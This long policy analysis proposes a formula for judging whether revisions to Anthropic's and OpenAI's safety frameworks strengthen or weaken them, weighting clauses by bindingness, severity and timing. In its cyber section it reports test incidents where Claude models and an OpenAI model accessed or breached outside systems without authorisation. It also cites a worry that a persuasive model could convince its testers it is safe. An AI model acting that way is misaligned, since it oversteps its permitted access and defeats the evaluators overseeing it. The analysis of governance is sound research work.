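The rewrite is ambiguous evidence of how binding the promise was. Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to keep it, which suggests that it was weak, but a company has little need to remove a clause that doesn't constrain it. Karnofsky complained that the old requirements distorted judgement about thresholds, which implies that they were already changing what people did, though in a direction nobody wanted. Williams and Freund see a similar danger in the escape clause, because using it would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that it added little risk even when it added a lot. So *b* should count only changes in the intended direction. Otherwise a clause that makes staff reluctant to report bad news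 would score as highly binding.

I find neither reading right for every situation.

 

The old promise was fairly firm if Anthropic had a clear lead, because no rival would then have triggered the escape clause. Version 3.0 keeps a narrower promise for that case, so much of what Anthropic removed was the promise for a close race, which the escape clause had already weakened most. The removed part therefore deserves a lower *b* than the old commitment as a whole, probably around step 3. Its *b* shouldn't be close to zero, because the escape clause was optional and using it would have meant publicly admitting how high the risk was.

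### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has an escape clause, under the heading "Marginal risk". The clause differs from both of Anthropic's in ways that affect *b*.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
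| Proof | A "compelling case", public as far as possible | No standard stated | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts |
| Lower limit on safeguards | None stated | None stated | More protective than the rival's |
| Other duties | Consult governments | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation | Acknowledge the change publicly and share information to support the comparison |

OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, a term it reserves for events that kill or badly injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This condition is weaker than it looks because OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and because almost any further release can seem to add little risk once a rival has released a dangerous system with poor safeguards.

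The lower limit is more binding. If two developers both adopt the clause, the one with stronger safeguards can weaken them until it is just above the other. The other can't then drop below it, because it too must stay more protective than its rival, so the two can't keep undercutting each other. But the limit still depends on the least careful developer, and it is easy to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards.

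OpenAI's changelog describes the clause as a clarification of its focus on marginal risk, but a reader comparing texts would normally count a new escape clause as a loss. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because OpenAI was always free to amend the framework when a rival moved first, and the clause at least commits it to a public acknowledgement and a lower limit. But OpenAI can still amend the framework and ignore those conditions, so they bind it only to the extent that an amendment would be slower or more embarrassing than using the clause.

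When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A rival's release can therefore influence an ordinary decision, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this factor publicly. This makes the conditions less valuable, since OpenAI may reach much the same result without meeting them.

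### What OpenAI's framework requires and what it allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) tested how binding the whole framework is. They used affordance theory, the study of what an object makes possible for its users. Their version sorts an object's effects into demands, requests, encouragement, discouragement, refusals and permission. People can work around all except demands and refusals. The researchers classified passages of the framework by their effect on OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks OpenAI prioritises with the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from the literature.

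"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" found that the framework requests evaluations in three of 24 risk categories and demands none. The framework also requests board oversight without demanding it, and allows the chief executive to bypass evaluations and reject safety recommendations. The paper concludes that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and that it guarantees no practice that would reduce risk.

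Coggins and colleagues' analysis of who can overrule whom is useful, and OpenAI's text supports most of it. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Coggins and colleagues doubt the safety committee's independence because chief executive Sam Altman co-led it, but that detail is out of date. They rely on the May 2024 announcement that created the committee, and Altman left it that September.

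Their scale is less useful for judging a revision. They find no demands partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every voluntary framework, before and after any revision, so on this scale a promise to halt development and a promise to run an evaluation both count as requests. The researchers also apply the standard unevenly. They find that the framework "refuses" to let the advisory group block the leadership, although a PDF can't enforce a refusal either. The refusal holds because the chief executive has power over the group, and examining power and incentives in the same way would show that some requests are firmer than others.

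The finding about Medium capabilities rests mainly on a changelog line in which OpenAI explains that it removed the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no operational part in its work. Requiring no extra safeguards at a level seems closer to allowing deployment than to encouraging it. OpenAI had already released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion, so removing the labels probably changed little. In the net verdict on the April 2025 revision, the removal counts as a loss with a low *b*.

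### What the law adds

Coggins and colleagues didn't analyse regulation, which could impose real requirements. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

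In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to implementing their framework and recording how and why they change it.

These rules discourage developers from breaking a clause that is in force, but do much less to stop them from weakening the clause first. A developer has to justify a change but doesn't need approval for it, and following a weak framework satisfies the rules as well as following a strong one. The published reasons can still help a reader, because they commit the developer to a stated purpose for the change.

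How much *b* rises also depends on which document the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the Californian law and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has separate compliance documents and leaves statutory definitions of "catastrophic risk" to them.

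A clause that appears in both documents can reach step 6. One that appears only in the voluntary document stays at the step its wording and exceptions give it, and the developer could probably weaken it without having to justify the change to the state. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly made a false claim to follow a voluntary safeguard might still be liable.

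The split can also make a gain easy to miss. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation and all four kinds of CBRN risk. Someone who counted the 2025 changes as losses would need to check how far the newer document makes up for them. That depends on whether its individual clauses require safeguards against these risks or only list them.

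### When a public goal does more than a binding clause

One objection to the scale is that it gives too much weight to a clause's form. Anthropic expects its non-binding Roadmap goals to act as a "forcing function" for work that competes with immediate commercial priorities and requires several parts of the company to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices. It shares the Roadmap with all full-time employees, publishes a redacted version, and must report missed goals in its Risk Reports. Because these goals apply every week, they may affect the company's work more than a binding clause with an exception so broad that the clause might never apply.

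The objection is correct about the definition. Since *b* measures changes in conduct, a dated public goal can score higher than a formal requirement. The old ASL-4 security standard, for example, might score below such a goal, because Anthropic never properly defined it and could have lowered it under the escape clause. Williams and Freund similarly say that the Roadmap's concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether the company's plans are realistic.

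The evidence that the goals change conduct is thin. The claim about a forcing function comes from Anthropic, and no independent study has tested it. Anthropic completed one goal almost three months early, but this does not show that it did the work because of the Roadmap. Goals that are meant to be achievable are also likely to include things the company would have done anyway, which makes *b* smaller even when the success rate is high.

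How much a company would lose by complying also matters. A public goal can probably get a security project funded when managers would otherwise have put it off. Fear of reporting a missed goal seems much less likely to make a company hold back a valuable model for six months while its rivals keep releasing theirs. A formal pause commitment with an exception might also fail to do that, but it at least calls for a pause. A reader can therefore give a Roadmap goal a higher *b* than the old pause commitment without treating the two as substitutes, because they call for different actions.

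Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. The goals would stay flexible, but others could check whether Anthropic had met the minimum, and part of the Roadmap would move from step 3 to step 5. If Anthropic reports missing an expensive goal and then spends more to meet it, that will be better evidence that the Roadmap works as a forcing function than a list of goals completed on time.

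## Weighting by the severity of the risk

A clause can bind a developer firmly and still matter little, because the harm it guards against is small. A death toll alone won't do as the severity weight, *s*, since a clause about a very deadly risk may hardly reduce that risk. A reader can build *s* from three parts:

*s* = *h* × *p* × *r*

- *h* is the harm if the risk occurs.
- *p* is how far the clause lowers the chance of that harm, assuming that the clause applies and the developer acts on it.
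- *r* is a multiplier for lost chances to put things right. It is 1 for most harms and higher for a harm that prevents people from correcting it later.

The chance that the clause applies and the chance that it changes conduct stay out of *p*, because *t* and *b* already cover them.

Raising the multiplier *r* for every lethal risk because death is irreversible would count deaths twice, since *h* already counts them in full. A better use for *r* is the sabotage category in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which concerns AI systems that could "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Such sabotage might not kill anyone at the time. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models.

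### A severity scale and the effect of a cut-off

Developers describe *h* in different terms. The scale below puts their markers in order. The positions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic markers are approximate because neither company gives figures.

| Level | Harm if the risk occurs | Nearest marker in a framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few deaths, or up to a few billion dollars | None |
| 2 | Dozens or hundreds of deaths, or tens of billions of dollars | Google DeepMind's tracked levels, for significant but not severe harm |
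| 3 | Thousands of deaths or more, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| 4 | Millions of deaths | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| 5 | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | The "existential threats" in Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk |

The numbers only rank the levels. Going from level 3 to level 4 can multiply the deaths by a thousand, but a reader who used 3 and 4 as weights would treat that as an increase of a third.

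OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work addresses many harms below the threshold. OpenAI tracks a severe risk only if it is also plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

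A cut-off like this can produce odd results when a reader uses it as a weight. Suppose one capability leads to five extra cyberattacks a year that cost $5 billion each, or $25 billion in total. Another creates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a single attack costing $300 billion, an expected loss of $3 billion. If the cut-off applies to each event, the first capability gets no weight, although its expected cost is about eight times as high. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adds up harms from separate events. It may, because one of the dangers it lists at its High cyber threshold is a large increase in the volume of existing attacks.

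A developer can reasonably use a severity cut-off to decide what its framework should cover. But a reader who uses the same cut-off to reach a net verdict gives zero weight to every removal the developer justifies by it. The developer could then raise the cut-off, drop the protections against risks that fall below it, and never appear to have weakened anything.

The threshold also differs between companies. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk without numbers, as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but perhaps not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, by contrast, designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity, according to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The tracked levels it added in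 April 2026 extend this approach to less extreme harms.

### How one extreme loss can outweigh many gains

Suppose a revision contains ten gains and one loss, all with the same *b* and *t*, and with *r* at 1. Each gain cuts one percentage point from the chance of an event that would kill 2,000 people. That prevents 20 expected deaths (0.01 × 2,000), so the ten gains together prevent 200. The loss adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an event that would kill 10 million people, which adds 1,000 expected deaths. The revision therefore weakened the framework, even though ten of its eleven changes were improvements.

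The break-even chance is 1 in 50,000, where the loss also amounts to 200 expected deaths. At 1 in 100,000, the loss amounts to only 100 and the verdict reverses. No such event has happened, so it's hard to imagine evidence that a careful reader could use to determine which of these chances is right.

In practice people extrapolate from smaller events. Suppose the loss adds 1 per cent to the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and that larger events become rarer according to a power law:

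P(at least *x* deaths) = 0.01 × (1,000 / *x*)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly the chance falls as events get larger. An event ten times as large is ten times less likely if α is 1, but only about three times less likely if α is 0.5. The table gives the expected deaths from the loss across events of all sizes, under two assumptions about the largest possible event.

| Largest event possible | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
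|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | About 2,000 | About 100 |
| 8 billion deaths | About 57,000 | About 170 |

If the gains are worth 200, the verdict is negative throughout the first column and positive throughout the second. Moving α from 0.5 to 1 changes the sign, even though both values give the same frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people. Including human extinction doesn't change the sign in either column.

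The example assumes a tail only for the loss, but a safeguard that prevents attacks that kill 2,000 people would probably prevent some larger ones too. If each gain also lowered the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths by one percentage point, and the same α applied, the gains would outweigh the loss ten to one for any α. Treating the two sides differently can be right, for instance when the loss concerns a pathogen that spreads by itself and the gains concern attacks that don't. A reader who does so should give a reason like that one, because adding a small chance of extinction to whichever change they already dislike can justify almost any verdict.

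### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. It rated a model Critical if the model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion at the time.

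OpenAI gave two main reasons for leaving persuasion risks out of the framework. It thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It also said these risks don't meet the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harms. OpenAI said it would continue to address them outside the framework by banning the use of its products for political manipulation and investigating influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework exists for catastrophic risks and "is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts were divided over the revision as a whole, though several praised its clearer risk categories.

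Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues explained that the threshold applies the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people.

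The two companies disagree less about severity than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe harm, so ordinary political spam doesn't meet it either. OpenAI judged persuasion as a whole category and found that it wasn't severe enough. They disagree about whether some form of manipulation could plausibly be severe enough, and so whether it is worth testing for.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz writes that the only test he could find that would exclude persuasion was "instantaneous or irremediable". He sees some sense in that test, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts is less urgent. But he objects that persuasion may itself prevent a remedy, because people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effect, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its testers that it isn't dangerous. He expects this problem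 to begin well below the old Critical level.

In the formula, Mowshowitz is arguing for a higher *r*. Suppose the same revision's improved biological thresholds, which he welcomed, are worth 20 units, and the lost persuasion category is worth 10 units before multiplying by *r*, with equal *b* and *t*. The two changes then add up to a gain of 10 at *r* = 1 and a loss of 10 at *r* = 3. The sign changes at *r* = 2, so the dispute between OpenAI and Mowshowitz is mostly about whether *r* should be above or below 2.

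Mowshowitz describes a mechanism but offers no evidence that a model has come close to it, so a very high *r* would be hard to defend. But OpenAI's reasons are better grounds for not making persuasion a tracked category than for dropping it altogether. In the same revision, OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and put nuclear and radiological risks there. Persuasion seems to fit that description at least as well, and including it would have taken little effort.

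A reader who scores both companies should use the same *h* and *r* for manipulation. Someone who credits Google DeepMind with a serious new safeguard can't also treat OpenAI's removal of one as minor cleanup, unless the difference lies in *p* or *b*, for example because OpenAI's other policies provide much of the same protection.

### Radiological, nuclear and cyber risks at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still covered chemical and biological weapons, but it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

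For nuclear weapons, *h* is large, so the better argument is that *p* is small. OpenAI made this argument when it moved the same risks to its research list. The expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, so help from a chatbot removes only one of several obstacles. Mowshowitz, who objected to most of OpenAI's other removals, accepted this one and considers biological risk by far the largest of the four.

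The argument is stronger for terrorists than for governments. In March 2025 Anthropic had added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Some states can obtain fissile material, and lack of expertise may be their main obstacle. The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, because a device that scatters radioactive material doesn't need fissile material. However, OpenAI expects radiological weapons to do much less harm than nuclear ones. The nuclear part of the removal therefore has a very high *h* and a low *p*, while the radiological part has a lower *h* and perhaps a somewhat higher *p*. Neither part deserves a weight of zero. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't keep these risks on a list for further research.

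Version 3.0 names weapons development among the fields where automated research could threaten international security. But Anthropic says its evaluations will cover only AI research for now, so this mention replaces little of what the revision removed.

The old policy committed Anthropic to less on cyber operations. It listed them as a capability under "active assessment", with no threshold and no required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic therefore removed only a stated intention to keep looking into the risk.

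The events of the following summer made that risk look more serious. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed the internet and other systems during security evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that the company blamed a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Meanwhile, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then said it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first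 model to meet the company's Critical cyber threshold.

These incidents are much stronger evidence about how likely cyber harm is than about how large it could be. The published accounts describe no damage close to OpenAI's bar for severe harm, but they show that models can break into real systems without being asked, which makes the route to a serious attack more plausible. This justifies raising *p* for clauses about cyber risk, since a good safeguard now has more to prevent.

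The removal still has a modest weight. Suppose a full cyber threshold with required safeguards was worth 30 units before the incidents, and a promise to assess the risk was worth a tenth of that. If the incidents triple both values, removing the promise loses 9 units, not 90, because the old policy never had a full threshold. It's fair to criticize the current policy for lacking one, but the revision didn't remove one.

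The incidents also concern loss of control. Anthropic traced them to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The policy still covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic cited the incidents in its August Risk Report when it raised one rating from "very low" to "low". That rating concerns smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). So Anthropic could take account of this evidence without a cyber category. But the policy no longer mentions deliberate misuse, where a person uses a capable model to attack a hospital or a power grid.

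Anthropic deals with part of that problem elsewhere. From January 2027 it will publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that details can also reach the public sooner. Faster disclosure may get flaws fixed earlier, but it doesn't limit what a model will do for an attacker.

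A reader judging whether the removal was reasonable in February should use what people knew then, but should include the summer's evidence when assessing the removal's downsides now.

### Evidence on relative severity

Comparisons across domains mostly rely on expert judgement. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by more than 100 contributors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but doesn't put them on a common scale. It describes experts as divided about how likely loss of control is. The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents.

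Forecasting panels give numerical estimates of risk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they could try to persuade each other. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The figures are median forecasts for the period to 2100.

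| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Both groups rated AI the most likely of the three to cause extinction, but superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. The two groups' medians for extinction from engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 100, more than enough to reverse the ten-gain example. The figures are better evidence about *h* than about *p*. They combine likelihood with harm, and the nuclear figures presumably reflect war between states that already have the weapons, which a clause about chatbots would do little to prevent.

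A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, comes closer to measuring *p*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, at 1.5 per cent if AI models matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and at 0.4 per cent if those models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders were mandatory. By these estimates, the two measures together lower the chance by 1.1 percentage points, or at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. One clause in one company's framework should be credited with only a fraction of that reduction, since the measures include a law and safeguards at other developers.

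Neither forecasting study gives a comparable figure for cyberattacks, so the evidence for how to weight cyber clauses is weaker than the evidence for biological ones.

A large survey ranks persuasion higher than OpenAI's framework does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about possible problems over the next thirty years, 79 per cent thought the manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73 per cent for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. These percentages show how many researchers were concerned, but they don't measure expected harm. A researcher can be very concerned about manipulation because it seems nearly certain, and about viruses because they could kill millions. Depending on the wording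 of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents also gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### Clauses that cover every domain

Some clauses don't address a particular risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess overall risk, and rules on board approval or whistleblowing apply whatever the danger is. A report on extinction risk helps prevent extinction only if someone reads it and acts, so a reporting rule's *p* in any one domain is usually small. Giving each clause the severity of the worst risk it touches would put almost every reporting rule at level 5 despite that small *p*.

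The consistent method is to work out *h* × *p* × *r* for each domain and add the results. Suppose a biological safeguard lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of an event that kills a million people, which is worth 1,000 expected deaths avoided. A reporting rule might do this, with *r* at 1 throughout:

| Domain | Deaths if the risk occurs | Fall in the chance | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
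| Biological | 1 million | 0.005 percentage points | 50 |
| Cyber | 2,000 | 0.1 percentage points | 2 |
| Loss of control | 10 million | 0.002 percentage points | 200 |

The total is 252, about a quarter of the value of the biological safeguard. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common. Most of the value comes from reducing the risk of loss of control, where the estimates are least reliable, so two readers who agree on everything else about a reporting rule can still differ tenfold on its weight.

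Reporting can reveal a danger that nobody has listed, an advantage that the sum leaves out. OpenAI's first framework named "unknown unknowns", and Mowshowitz criticised the company for dropping them in favour of revising the framework once a new risk becomes known. A broad duty to report can fill some of that gap, but only for dangers that the developer itself considers part of overall risk. If Anthropic's staff leave nuclear and cyber misuse out of Risk Reports because the policy no longer lists them, removing those categories also made the reporting duty less valuable.

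## Weighting by how soon a clause could apply

A firm clause against a severe risk does nothing if the developer rewrites it before the risk arrives. So far, *t* has meant the chance that a clause's trigger occurs within a stated period. Readers instead need the chance that the trigger occurs within that period while the clause is still in force.

### The timing formula

This chance depends on two yearly rates. λ is the rate at which the trigger occurs, and μ is the rate at which the developer removes or seriously loosens the clause. A rate of 1 means an average of one event a year, which gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one event in a given year.

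If both rates are constant and neither affects the other, the chance that neither event has happened after *x* years is e^(−(λ + μ)*x*). Adding up the chances that the trigger arrives at each moment while the clause still stands gives, for a period of *T* years:

*t* = λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)*T*))

The fraction is the chance that the trigger comes before the amendment. The bracket is the chance that at least one of the two happens within the period. The table gives *t* for a five-year period.

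| | Never rewritten (μ = 0) | Rewritten every four years on average (μ = 0.25) | Rewritten every year on average (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near threshold, about one year away (λ = 1) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Distant threshold, about ten years away (λ = 0.1) | 39% | 24% | 9% |

Yearly rewriting halves the value of the near clause but cuts the value of the distant one by more than three quarters, which can reverse a verdict. Suppose a revision removes a clause at the distant threshold with a severity of 10 and adds one at the near threshold with a severity of 3, both with *b* at 0.5. If nobody ever rewrites the policy, the loss is 0.5 × 10 × 0.39, or about 2.0, and the gain is about 1.5, so the revision weakened the framework. With yearly rewriting, the loss falls to 0.45 and the gain to 0.75, so the revision strengthened it. The break-even λ for the distant threshold is then about 0.18, so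 the revision is still a weakening for a reader who expects that threshold in less than five or six years.

Frequent rewriting is therefore a reason to favour revisions that replace distant commitments with duties that apply soon. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy roughly did this by dropping the ASL-4 security requirement and adding regular Risk Reports.

Only revisions that loosened the clause in question, or clauses like it, should count towards μ. Anthropic made eight revisions in the 2.8 years to July 2026, or 2.9 a year, but most of them left any given clause alone. The removal under review shouldn't count either, because every removal would then be evidence that the clause was short-lived anyway, and so would reduce its own weight. Amendment can also be counted twice, since a promise that is easy to amend already has a lower *b*. One way to avoid this is to let *t* cover amendments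 made before the trigger and *b* cover those made after it.

### Requirements that need years of preparation

The formula treats a clause as having no effect until it is triggered, which is wrong for requirements that take a long time to meet. A company that must protect its models from state attackers at some future threshold has to hire people and redesign its systems years before reaching it. Removing the requirement can therefore change its budget immediately, even if the threshold is far away.

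In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described its safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It expected that meeting the ASL-3 security standard alone would require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It also set a checkpoint for its two research thresholds, well before either one. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic aimed to be close to ASL-3 security by then.

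There is some evidence that preparation of this kind happened. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3, including decoy weights to catch intruders and a rule that several people must authorise access to model weights. About seven months later, it announced that it was applying ASL-3. But many of the security measures were already in place when it published the plans, and it narrowed the standard on insiders shortly before applying it.

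A reader can handle preparation by splitting the clause into two entries. The response at the threshold keeps the *t* from the formula. The preparation needs a different probability, because security work that a company has finished usually survives a change of policy. That probability is the chance that the dangerous model arrives at all, which for the distant threshold above is 39 per cent over five years, compared with 9 per cent for the response. With a severity of 10 and a *b* of 0.5 for the response and 0.2 for the preparation, the response is worth 0.45 and the preparation 0.78. The two overlap, since a company that has prepared well has less left to do at the threshold, so the total should be somewhat below 1.23. A reader who used only the formula would still miss more than half of the clause's value.

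The weak point in this argument is the *b* for preparation. A company that expects to amend a requirement before it applies has little reason to spend money on meeting it. Karnofsky estimated that security against states was at least two years away without something like a pause, which suggests that the ASL-4 requirement had not produced all the necessary work by February 2026, though it may have produced some. Anthropic's security spending before and after the rewrite would be much better evidence than the wording of either policy.

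### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. In version 2.2, the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could do an entry-level researcher's work, and it required ASL-3 security and the affirmative case described earlier. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case for it too.

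Anthropic based its number for AI R&D-5 on past progress. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, computing power for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and improvements after initial training added a factor of 3, for a combined gain of about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress at that rate, compressed into one, would be a gain of 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

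By early 2026 the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was close. On 10 February Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Under version 2.2, a model counted as having crossed a threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was far enough below. Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and the affirmative case two weeks later, so there were no grounds for treating their removal as the loss of a distant clause.

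Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, which it described as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and no longer required ASL-4 security at that threshold. Version 3.1 clarified that this referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which greatly changes when the threshold would be met.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, gives a simple model of the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress speeds up with the square root of labour. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms and training compute each contribute a threefold gain. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve at three times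 their usual pace for total progress to double (1 + 3 = 2 × 2), which takes nine times the labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and total progress by about 20 per cent.

On one reading, the trigger is a twofold gain in productivity, and on the other it is something like a ninefold gain. Cotra's range is four- to ninefold at the start of the acceleration, rising to perhaps tenfold now because good ideas get harder to find. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their own gain at about twelvefold in informal polls, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those answers are even roughly right, Anthropic passed the twofold threshold well before the ninefold one. But when METR (2026) reviewed the February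 Risk Report in May, it warned that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

In its May review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Its second criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. By August, Anthropic was measuring that speedup.

### The August report and METR's review

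The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, just short of the threshold. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, though it thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining it.

METR, which also read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of 15 July, was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used the private report's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 and thought the public version understated it.

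Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 1.97 figure came from one leading indicator, and that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The same private report called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. So 1.97 is best read as "about two", with doubt in both directions, and it can't show that a threshold of exactly 2 was still uncrossed.

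METR published a broader study of Anthropic on the same day. From benchmark scores, it estimated that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 and that its best guess for AI's share of the current speed-up is about 80 per cent. The current policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, so AI's share is probably high enough, and the remaining doubt is about the pace. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

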